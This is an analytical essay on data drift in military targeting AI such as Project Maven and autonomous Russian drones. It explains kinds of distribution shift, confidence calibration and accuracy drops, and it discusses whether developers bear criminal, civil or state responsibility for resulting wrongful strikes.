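# Data Drift in Military Targeting AI and the Responsibility of Its Developers

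## Learned targeting systems and the people who build and run them

A learned targeting system is software trained on examples, rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to detect, classify or rank possible military targets. Some of these systems make recommendations to people and others steer weapons. All of them work best when wartime conditions resemble their training examples, so their performance can decline as a war changes.

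In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on the criminal responsibility of programmers, Marta Bo writes that opponents' constantly changing tactics can cause "data drift", in which changes that are hard to foresee make a weapon system fail. Bo adds that such a failure may not be imputable to a programmer, meaning the law could not treat it as the programmer's own doing.

Whether that is right depends on how these systems work, who makes which decisions, and which kind of responsibility is at issue.

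### From labelled images to an alert

Militaries have used computers in targeting for decades, mostly with hand-written rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that an engineer can read and check. Nobody can write down a comparable formula for recognizing a missile launcher from above when it is half covered by a net, so developers train a neural network to learn one from examples.

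The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, says that Maven's image-recognition algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". To label an image, a person draws a box around an object and gives it a class from a fixed list. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a US Army targeting officer, writes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that the list for one Maven tool includes mobile missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and surface vessels. A model can only report classes on its list, so it either ignores any other object or labels it as something it resembles.

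Training then fits the network to the labels. In the simplest design, the network takes an image *x* and returns a number *p*(*c* | *x*) for every class *c*, and these numbers add up to 1. The penalty for one example is −ln *p*(correct label | *x*), which is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct label 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, in small steps that lower the average penalty over all the examples.

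If night images make up one in a thousand training examples, they carry about a thousandth of the weight in the average error, so a network can do badly on them and still achieve a low average. Training rewards accuracy on the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the data. Developers also hold back some labelled images as a test. When those images come from the same places and months as the rest, a good result shows only how the model does in those places and months.

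The delivered model is usually a frozen model, meaning its parameters don't change until someone installs a new version. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the narrow AI systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years as fixed and limited to one task each. Because a frozen model doesn't change, any drift is in the world around it.

The model scores each object it finds in a new image, and software raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. In an invented example, an area contains 50 missile launchers and 5,000 other vehicles. At a threshold of 0.5, the model might flag 45 launchers and 250 other vehicles, so about 15% of its alerts are right. At 0.9, it might flag 30 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so about 55% of its alerts are right, but it misses 20 launchers instead of 5. Whoever sets the threshold in any such system decides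 how many missed targets to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against ground truth (independently verified knowledge of what the objects were) under conditions like the present ones.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

After the alert, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

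Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, is a decision-support system now in heavy use. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models find possible targets in live drone or satellite feeds and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user reviews the label, selects the target, and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

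Learned targeting systems are now used on a new scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

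The platform also contains a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. A single recommendation can therefore draw on several models from different developers, each trained on different data.

The clearest recent example of an autonomous weapon comes from Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drones chose their own final targets. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas, and they were not transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers containing unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code that, the investigators said, showed which kinds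 of object the drones had learned to recognise and attack. According to the investigators, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself selects a target such as a propane tank.

This evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The account is detailed enough to illustrate how such a weapon works, but it leaves some doubt about that strike.

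It also shows that the two kinds of system are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose the tank. Similarly, a person who approves a machine's proposals with little scrutiny adds less judgement than the phrase "decision support" implies, and Nadibaidze and colleagues use the phrase with that reservation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a single regulatory category for any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. It groups them because both kinds share technical weaknesses, including drift after deployment. An older weapon such as Israel's Harpy, which has homed in on radar signals since the late 1980s, falls outside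 the category because its simple tracking functions behave predictably. This grouping seems right for questions about drift, because a model that mistakes a tractor for a launcher makes the same error whether its output goes to a screen or to a drone's steering. The kind of system matters more when asking who could have caught the error.

### Who decides what

Bo defines a programmer as a person who writes programs that give instructions to computers, but acknowledges that the word is a simplification, since developers, data labellers, component makers and manufacturers all take part in building a system. The claim about data drift therefore concerns one of several roles.

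| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Data collectors and labellers | Which places, seasons and sensors the examples come from; what each object in an image counts as |
| Model developers | Which classes the model can report, how it trains, how they test it, when a new version is ready |
| Integrator | Which models and data feeds go into the working system, what the user sees beside an alert, often the default threshold |
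| Acquisition office | What to buy, what accuracy and testing the contract demands, whether it pays for updates |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the state can use a new weapon or method lawfully, and within what limits |
| Commander | Which kinds of target matter, how much evidence is enough, whether to attack |
| Operator | Whether to accept a particular alert, or where and when to launch a weapon that will select its own target |

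In Maven, different organisations fill these positions. The NGA took over the imagery side of the programme in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and has produced its image-recognition models. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the agency gave the start-up Enabled Intelligence a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over at most seven years. Palantir is the integrator. According to CSIS, in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of Maven Smart System to move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and made the platform a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget.

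Officials above the acquisition office can also change what the office must require. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board has authority to waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. A developer may therefore deliver a model under testing rules that are looser or stricter than it would have chosen.

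The legal reviewer's task comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

Chabrier-Montijo's 2023 account describes the last two positions in practice. The commander approves three documents in advance: a list of the targets most worth hitting, standards for how good the information on a target must be, and a table that matches targets to means of attack. Analysts check each detection against these documents and send those that pass to the artillery's fire-control system. The corps also trains analysts to handle large volumes, using an exercise called "1000 Decisions an hour" that gives them thousands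 of detections. If the name is a literal rate and the work fell evenly on a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, the size CSIS gives for this corps, each person would have about 72 seconds per decision.

The positions overlap in practice. The same analysts help to build later models, because developers use their decisions to accept or reject detections as feedback. Developers may also stay involved after delivery. Bo notes that programmers of autonomous weapons might have to update the system or modify its target parameters before or even during an operation.

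In Maven, the targeting decision depends on both a commander's target list and an analyst's check. In the Molniya case, no analyst sees a yellow box, and whoever decided that the drone should recognise propane tanks made much of the targeting decision weeks or months ahead. That person's name is not public. Nvidia makes the drone's computer but does not sell it in Russia, where buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

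### Duties in attack

An attack must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, whichever system proposed it. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective.

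An alert helps with only part of the legal judgement about a strike. An operator can't tell from a high score for "truck" who is using the truck. A propane tank may be a military objective if an army is drawing fuel from it and a civilian object if not, but it looks the same from the air either way. The military advantage of a strike is not visible in an image. Drift makes the alert less reliable, but even with a perfectly accurate detector, the commander and the operator would still have to make most of the legal judgement themselves.

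### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a model gives a water truck a high score as a missile launcher, an analyst accepts the alert, and a strike kills the driver. The word "responsible" has several senses, and the developer may be responsible for the death in some of them but not others.

A person is causally responsible for a strike if their actions contributed to it. If the strike would not have happened without the model's error, and the error would not have happened without a gap in the training images, then whoever chose the images is causally responsible. So are the analyst, the commander and the official who bought the system. Causal responsibility in this sense is easy to establish, but it does little to determine who is to blame.

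Moral responsibility, meaning who deserves blame, depends on what people knew or should have known, what they could have done differently, and how much care they took. A developer who saw the model fail on water trucks and shipped it anyway deserves more blame than one who had no reason to suspect a problem, even if their code is identical.

Criminal responsibility requires a court to find that a particular person carried out the conduct that defines a crime, with the required state of mind. In targeting, the relevant offences are mainly war crimes, such as directing an attack against civilians. Because a conviction can lead to prison, prosecutors must meet a high standard of proof.

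Civil responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation. It can fall on a company as well as on a person, and courts usually apply a lower standard of proof than in criminal cases. Some legal systems make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without a finding of carelessness.

State responsibility arises when conduct attributable to a state under international law, including the conduct of its armed forces, breaches one of its international obligations. The state then owes reparation, even if no guilty individual has been identified.

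Bo's claim is about criminal responsibility. Even if it is correct, the company that built the model could still owe damages to the driver's family, or the state that fired the weapon could still have breached its duty to take precautions.

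## What data drift is and how it produces wrong targets

Bo ties data drift to opponents who keep changing their tactics. A model can also lose accuracy when snow falls, refugees fill a road, or grit scratches a camera lens. In each case, the inputs the model receives in use no longer match its training distribution. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and data drift is distribution shift that develops over time after a system enters service.

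The terminology of data drift is less settled than the mathematics. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, use "data drift" when the training data no longer reflect the situation a weapon works in, and "model drift" for a wider group of changes that includes new legal definitions and new uniforms. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, count eight names for a single kind of shift.

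### Which part of the distribution changes

Let *x* be the image of a vehicle and *y* its correct label, either "military" or "civilian". The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each pairing of image and label occurs. It splits into two factors in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*x*) is how often each image occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a vehicle with that appearance is military or civilian. *P*(*y*) is each class's share of the traffic, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the range of appearances within a class. If the joint distribution changes, at least one factor in each product must change. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

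In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, *P*(*y* | *x*), does not. A military truck under snow is still a military truck, but images of snow-covered trucks, rare in the training data, become common. Images containing rubble likewise become common when a front line reaches a city. The model fails because it learned only an approximation of the relationship between images and correct answers, and that approximation tends to be poor where training images were scarce. González and colleagues describe how performance deteriorates when kinds of images that were scarce in training become common in use.

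Besides weather, the causes listed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) include faulty sensors, gaps in the collected data, and use in a setting the designers did not plan for. In *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) gives the example of a ship detector trained on thousands of varied images that still fails when the weather changes. Puscas calls this brittleness, and adds that a brittle model can work very well within its limits. The definition of covariate shift does not specify how much accuracy a model loses, so the loss in snow has to be measured for each model.

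In prior shift, the frequency of each class, *P*(*y*), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, *P*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. For example, if an armoured brigade withdraws and residents return, military vehicles might fall from 20% of traffic to 2%, while tanks and cars look the same as before.

Prior shift still changes the probability that an ambiguous image shows a military target. By Bayes' theorem, *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*) / *P*(*x*), so changing *P*(*y*) generally changes *P*(*y* | *x*). Suppose a type of canvas-covered truck is four times as common among military vehicles as among civilian ones. If military vehicles make up 20% of traffic, a truck of this type has a 50% chance of being military, but if they make up 2%, the chance falls to about 7.5%.

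In concept drift, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes because the correct label for the same object has changed. For example, an army may capture enemy tanks and use them in battle, or a militia may change sides and keep its uniforms. The images stay the same, but their old labels are now wrong.

A detector that labels a captured tank "enemy tank" is wrong, but one that labels it "tank" is still correct, and the mistake lies with whoever assumes that the tank is hostile. A developer who chooses physical classes such as "tank" leaves the question of allegiance to the commander and the operator, who are more likely to know about the capture.

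Real changes often combine these kinds of shift, and opponents can cause any of them on purpose. New vehicle types that are not in the model's list of classes may also appear.

### One detector under three sets of conditions

Consider an invented drone with a detector that finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. The proportion of military vehicles it finds is its recall, *r*. The proportion of civilian vehicles it flags is its false-alarm rate, *f*. If military vehicles make up a share *s* of traffic, then

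share of alerts that are correct = *rs* / [*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)]

The table applies this formula to 1,000 vehicles, first under the original conditions, then after the brigade has left, and finally after winter has also made the detector worse.

| | Original conditions | Brigade gone | Brigade gone, detector worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 800 | 980 | 980 |
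| Correct alerts | 0.90 × 200 = 180 | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | 0.60 × 20 = 12 |
| False alerts | 0.05 × 800 = 40 | 0.05 × 980 = 49 | 0.10 × 980 = 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 180 / 220 ≈ 82% | 18 / 67 ≈ 27% | 12 / 110 ≈ 11% |
| Military vehicles missed | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Overall error | 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% | 51 / 1,000 = 5.1% | 106 / 1,000 = 10.6% |

When the brigade leaves, the share of correct alerts falls from about 82% to 27%, even though the model has not changed and still recognises each kind of vehicle as well as before. González and colleagues explain that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as long as *P*(*x* | *y*) does. The share falls because there are far fewer military vehicles to find and slightly more civilian ones to mistake for them.

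The overall error falls at the same time, from 6.0% to 5.1%, because civilian vehicles are easier for the detector to classify and there are now more of them. The detector would still meet a contract requirement of 94% overall accuracy. But if an officer acts on 100 alerts and no later check catches the mistakes, about 18 of the targets are civilian vehicles under the original conditions, about 73 after the brigade leaves, and about 89 in winter.

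To restore the original 82% with military vehicles at 2% of traffic, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4% without losing recall. Raising the alert threshold alone would not achieve this, because it also lowers recall.

The winter recall of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10% can arise without any change in how the detector treats a particular kind of vehicle. Suppose it finds 95% of military vehicles in the open and 45% of those partly covered by snow. If snow covers one military vehicle in ten, average recall is 90%. If snow covers seven in ten, it is 60%. Suppose also that the detector flags 24% of civilian heavy trucks and 4% of other civilian vehicles. When heavy trucks are 5% of civilian traffic, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If families leave and aid convoys arrive, so that heavy trucks reach 30%, the rate rises to 10%.

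González and colleagues call this type of change local covariate shift. The "civilian" class contains subgroups that the labels do not record, and their proportions change. If the developers had labelled heavy trucks as a separate class, they could have treated the arrival of aid convoys as a simple change in class shares. A single average false-alarm rate hides the system's weakness on heavy trucks until the trucks arrive.

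Without ground truth, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose alerts fall from 220 to 67 per 1,000 vehicles. The brigade may have left, as in the table. Or all 200 military vehicles may still be there under snow, with the detector finding only 27 of them and still flagging 40 civilian ones. The number of alerts is the same, but the detector misses 2 military vehicles in the first case and 173 in the second. The images contain more information than the count, but even they may not show which shift occurred. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift under the paper's assumptions. To find out, someone has to verify what some of the vehicles were.

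### Why confidence scores can stay high

A frozen model has no general mechanism that lowers its scores when drift makes it less accurate, though a user might expect one. It gives the same image the same score whatever has changed around it.

Scores that match the observed frequencies are called calibrated. González and colleagues stress that calibration holds for a particular set of data, and that a model can't in general be well calibrated for two sets with different class shares. Suppose the drone's scores were calibrated when military vehicles were 20% of traffic. A score of 0.9 then meant odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle was military. When the brigade withdraws, the odds that any vehicle is military, before anyone looks at its image, fall from 20:80 to 2:98, a factor of about 12. The screen still shows 0.9 for the same vehicle image, but the true odds are now about 0.73 to 1, or a probability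 of 42%.

Software can correct this error if someone knows the new class shares. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes an adjustment that uses Bayes' theorem in the same way as the calculation above. In a war, however, the drone is often sent partly to find out what share of the vehicles on a road are military. The adjustment also assumes that each class looks the same as before, so it can give a wrong answer if snow has changed how the vehicles look.

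Covariate shift affects scores differently, because the model has to score images unlike any in its training data. Many models add up weighted evidence to get a total, *z*, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Suppose a detector uses engine heat as evidence that a vehicle is military, and a typical military engine gives *z* = 2.2 and a score of 0.90. A civilian truck with a sun-baked metal roof might give *z* = 4.4 and a score of 0.99. The truck scores higher even though it is less like the training examples than any real target is. Training penalises high scores on wrong answers only for images in the training set, so if the set contains no sun-baked roofs, training does not directly lower the scores they receive.

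With concept drift, the images may contain nothing unusual. A captured tank looks like every other tank of its type, so the model gives it the old label with the same confidence as before. Confidence scores may fall in some shifts, especially if the new images resemble several classes at once. A drop is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but high scores are only weak evidence that the model's labels are still correct.

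### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one setting can be expected to work in another. They proved an upper limit on its error in the new setting:

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½*d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how different the two domains are for a given class of models, such as all networks with the same design. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of images from the training domain and some fraction from the new one. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the total error of the best shared model, which is the one with the lowest sum of errors in the training domain and the new one.

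In the new setting, the delivered model can be wrong only where the best shared model is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½*d* higher than in the training domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits proves the formula. If the training-domain error is 6%, ½*d* is 8% and λ is 4%, the error in the new setting can't exceed 18%.

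A developer can estimate two of the three terms. Ordinary tests measure the training-domain error, and the developer can estimate the divergence without labeling the new images. Ben-David and colleagues suggest approximating it by mixing old and new images and training a model to tell them apart. The more easily the model does so, the greater the divergence.

The third term, λ, depends on the correct labels in the new setting, which a force in the field usually lacks. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that matter most for their theory, and say that if it is large, training only on the old domain cannot be expected to produce a good model. It can be large when equipment has been captured. Suppose that 10% of the images in each setting show tanks that changed sides between the two. A model that gives these tanks the same label in both settings will be wrong about them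 in one, so λ is at least 10%. The images themselves have not changed, so the divergence could be zero, and a developer who looked only at unlabelled images would see no sign of the problem.

The bound is also too loose to certify a large neural network. When developers estimate the divergence from a finite number of images, the theorem adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of the models. For a family of models with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of one million, and a million images from each setting, that term alone is above 20, or 2,000%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The formula is still useful for understanding what error in a new setting depends on.

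Even a tight bound would limit only the overall error, which is the wrong quantity for many targeting decisions. In the running example, the overall error fell when the brigade left, so any bound that held before would still hold, even though most of the alerts had become wrong.

### Faults that resemble drift

A detector can perform badly on its first day because its training data never matched the place where it is used. A 2021 Economist article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, gives the example of a weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms, which would be less reliable against Chinese ones. The formulas above also apply to this case, but it isn't drift because nothing has changed since training. Anyone who knew where the weapon was going could have compared the training images with conditions there before delivery.

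Hodge and colleagues distinguish between conditions outside a system's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which engineers intend it to work, and conditions inside that domain that the training data covers poorly. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a European car's sign detector, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it but poorly covered. In targeting, a commander who takes a desert system into a forest is using it outside its domain, whereas a developer who promised forest performance on the basis of too few forest images has left part of the domain poorly covered.

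First-day mismatch and drift can be hard to tell apart when development takes a long time. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. The study looked at software that detects network intrusions and malware, so it doesn't show how quickly images of vehicles become outdated as training data. But a targeting model will also be out of date on delivery if the war has changed during two years of labelling, training and contracting. Using only recent images would reduce the mismatch but leave fewer images to learn from.

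A stale target record is a different fault from data drift. Suppose analysts list a building as a barracks, then the army moves out and a clinic moves in, but nobody updates the entry. A strike based on that entry hits the clinic even if every model in the system works perfectly. Someone would have to correct the entry, since retraining the detector would not change it. The two faults can combine, for instance when developers use old database entries as training labels, or when an operator trusts a doubtful alert because it matches an old entry.

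Drift in a frozen model also differs from a change in the model itself. Some systems can keep learning in use, so their parameters change between missions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list adaptivity and drift after deployment as separate problems. Scoring an archived image again can help to distinguish them. A frozen model should give the image the same score in June as in March if the rest of the software is unchanged, but a model that has kept learning may give a different one.

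Learning during use can help a model keep up with a changing war, but it can also make errors worse. If the drone's detector treated every alert that an operator accepted as a confirmed military vehicle, and the operator accepted all 67 alerts in the table's middle column, the detector would learn from 49 false examples and 18 true ones. This would add to the errors that changes in the war had already caused.

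### Failures that are certain in general and unknown in particular

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats drift as one of several data problems in military autonomous systems. These systems need data from their surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data their developers used to build and test them. War makes each of these requirements hard to meet. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment.

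Coverage of Holland Michel's report gives examples. A weapon meant to attack only machines might collect incomplete data about a building and attack people inside it. Dust on a sensor degrades an image, and in a certain light a single speck might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military. An opponent might feed false location data to a scouting robot through a mobile phone tower. A camera system trained in the glare of a New Mexico missile range might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

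The headlight is, strictly, an example of distribution shift. The others can cause such a shift, since dusty images differ from clean ones, but they can also cause a wrong answer when the training data were suitable. Evidence that a system received bad data on the day of a strike therefore does not by itself show drift.

Testing can't remove the problem, because developers build and check a system on a limited sample of data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes the report's statement that "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield". Spazian and colleagues add that hidden interactions within a system, or between systems working together, can create feedback loops. Errors also spread through people. In one of Holland Michel's scenarios, a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that few civilians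 are likely to be in an area, and soldiers act on this information without time to check it.

Holland Michel calls the resulting failures known unknowns, meaning that they are certain to occur in some form but nobody can predict which. Popular Science gives two examples. If tests show that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for people, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the alert until after the shooting.

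In an announcement from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel described the failures of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". But some kinds of shift are much easier to foresee than others. Nobody could list every arrangement of radiators that resembles a squad of soldiers. Anyone who knows the drone's recall and false-alarm rate, however, can calculate before its first flight that most of its alerts will be wrong if military vehicles fall to 2% of traffic. Developers also know that winter will come, even if they can't predict which snow-covered trucks the model will misclassify.

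Spazian and colleagues see a paradox about responsibility. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically have anticipated, yet knowing that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. The strength of that reason depends on how precisely a person must be able to describe a failure in advance. A developer can do little with the knowledge that some alerts will be wrong, which is true of every detector, but can test for and warn about a particular danger, such as a detector flagging a quarter of heavy trucks when aid convoys use heavy trucks.

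## How much accuracy falls when terrain, season or sensor changes

There are few public figures on how much accuracy military targeting models lose in new conditions, and those that exist are rough. They come from officials' remarks and journalism, and few come with a definition of "accuracy". In most of them, a model that worked tolerably in one setting was wrong more often than right in the next.

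### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

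Simpson did not give the program's score on the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown. He also did not say how many images the second trial used. If the program was right in 5 cases out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. With 500 out of 2,000, the range would be about 23% to 27%, but both ranges are far below 90%.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Simpson described two of the eight possible combinations, so the result doesn't show whether the overhead view alone would have made the program fail, or whether the program would have worked on several missiles with the old sensor.

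The confidence figure is the most informative part of the test. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is right, while a success rate of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the program's odds were too high by a factor of 27. The cause is more likely to be covariate shift than a fall in the share of real targets, which can also make scores too high. The missiles looked different, and the program had no basis for scoring the new views. The share of real targets is unlikely to have fallen, because the second sensor was used to look for more missiles than the first.

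Simpson said the algorithm was not to blame: "It's because we fed it the wrong training data." If he is right, the fault already existed when the second trial began, so it was a mismatch between training and use rather than drift. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test of an experimental program, not the performance of any weapon in service.

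### Project Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

In December 2017, Project Maven deployed its first product, which identified objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week after combat trials began, the product recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One.

Later accounts are much less flattering. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. The software sometimes helped later, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review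 of the book, adds that the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

The two figures may describe different places, since Trajectory puts the first deployment in the Middle East. Both could also be true of the same model. If a video shows 100 people and vehicles, and the model finds 80 of them but also wrongly marks 100 rocks, bushes and shadows, it has found 80% of the people and vehicles, but only 80 of its 180 detections, or 44%, are correct.

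By May 2018, within months of Maven's first deployment, the people running the project knew that accuracy depended on place. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, its deputy chief, told a conference that an algorithm suited to one part of the world "won't be perfect for another area", C4ISRNET reported. He expected to have separate algorithms for separate regions, and described models that made "a few silly mistakes" when first used somewhere new, such as mistaking a palm tree for a person. He gave no error rates.

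The numbers for later years come almost entirely from Manson. Manson visited the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that tested the system, and then discussed the system in Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024). Manson gave further figures to The Wire China after finishing the book.

| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, dusty ground | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
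| Philippines, green jungle | 30%, or "30 percent accuracy or lower" | *Point, click, destroy*; The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, reported in February 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps | Bloomberg |
| Snow, cloud or a new type of object, reported in February 2024 | As low as 30% | Bloomberg |
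| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These rows all come from one reporter's interviews, so they aren't independent evidence, and there is little to check them against. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. He also wonders whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Still, the officials had little reason to invent failures, and the low scores fit what Floyd said publicly in 2018.

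If the Afghan and Philippine figures measure the same thing, the share of errors rose from 30% to 70%. The background had changed from yellow to green, but Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both a change in the appearance of familiar objects and the presence of objects that were rare or absent in the models' training data.

The models used in Ukraine had learned mainly from Middle Eastern imagery, and in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) Manson says that they were at first not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". They also could not recognise tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which analysts needed them to do to assess strike damage. Recognising a wreck is partly a new task, so a model could also fail at it in a desert.

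Some of the trouble came from data transmission rather than recognition. Manson told Fresh Air (2026) that data crossed the Atlantic up to four times as it moved through the system, which caused eight-second delays and sometimes lost information. An analyst who missed a tank for that reason might well have blamed the model.

### What 60% against 84% means

In the table's most specific comparison, from February 2024, soldiers could "correctly identify a tank" about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Unnamed experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall to 30% in bad conditions. These figures appear to be recall, the share of real tanks found. If so, out of 100 tanks, the soldiers would miss 16, Maven would miss 40, and Maven in snow might miss 70.

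If the figures instead describe how often the label "tank" is right, 40 of every 100 objects that Maven called tanks were something else, and perhaps 70 of every 100 in snow. This would be much more dangerous for civilians. Bloomberg does not say which reading is correct, or whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same images.

Bloomberg also gives no human score for snow or cloud. Soldiers find a half-buried tank harder to recognise too, so the gap between people and software in winter could be wider or narrower than the 24 points reported for ordinary conditions. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff found it hard to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for humans. They also argued that comparing software with people was unfair, since software can search far more ground than an analyst and pass on what it finds for a person to check.

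That defence depends on how many false alarms the person has to check. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000. If the area holds 50 tanks and the model finds 60% of them, 30 of its 1,030 detections are right, or about 3%.

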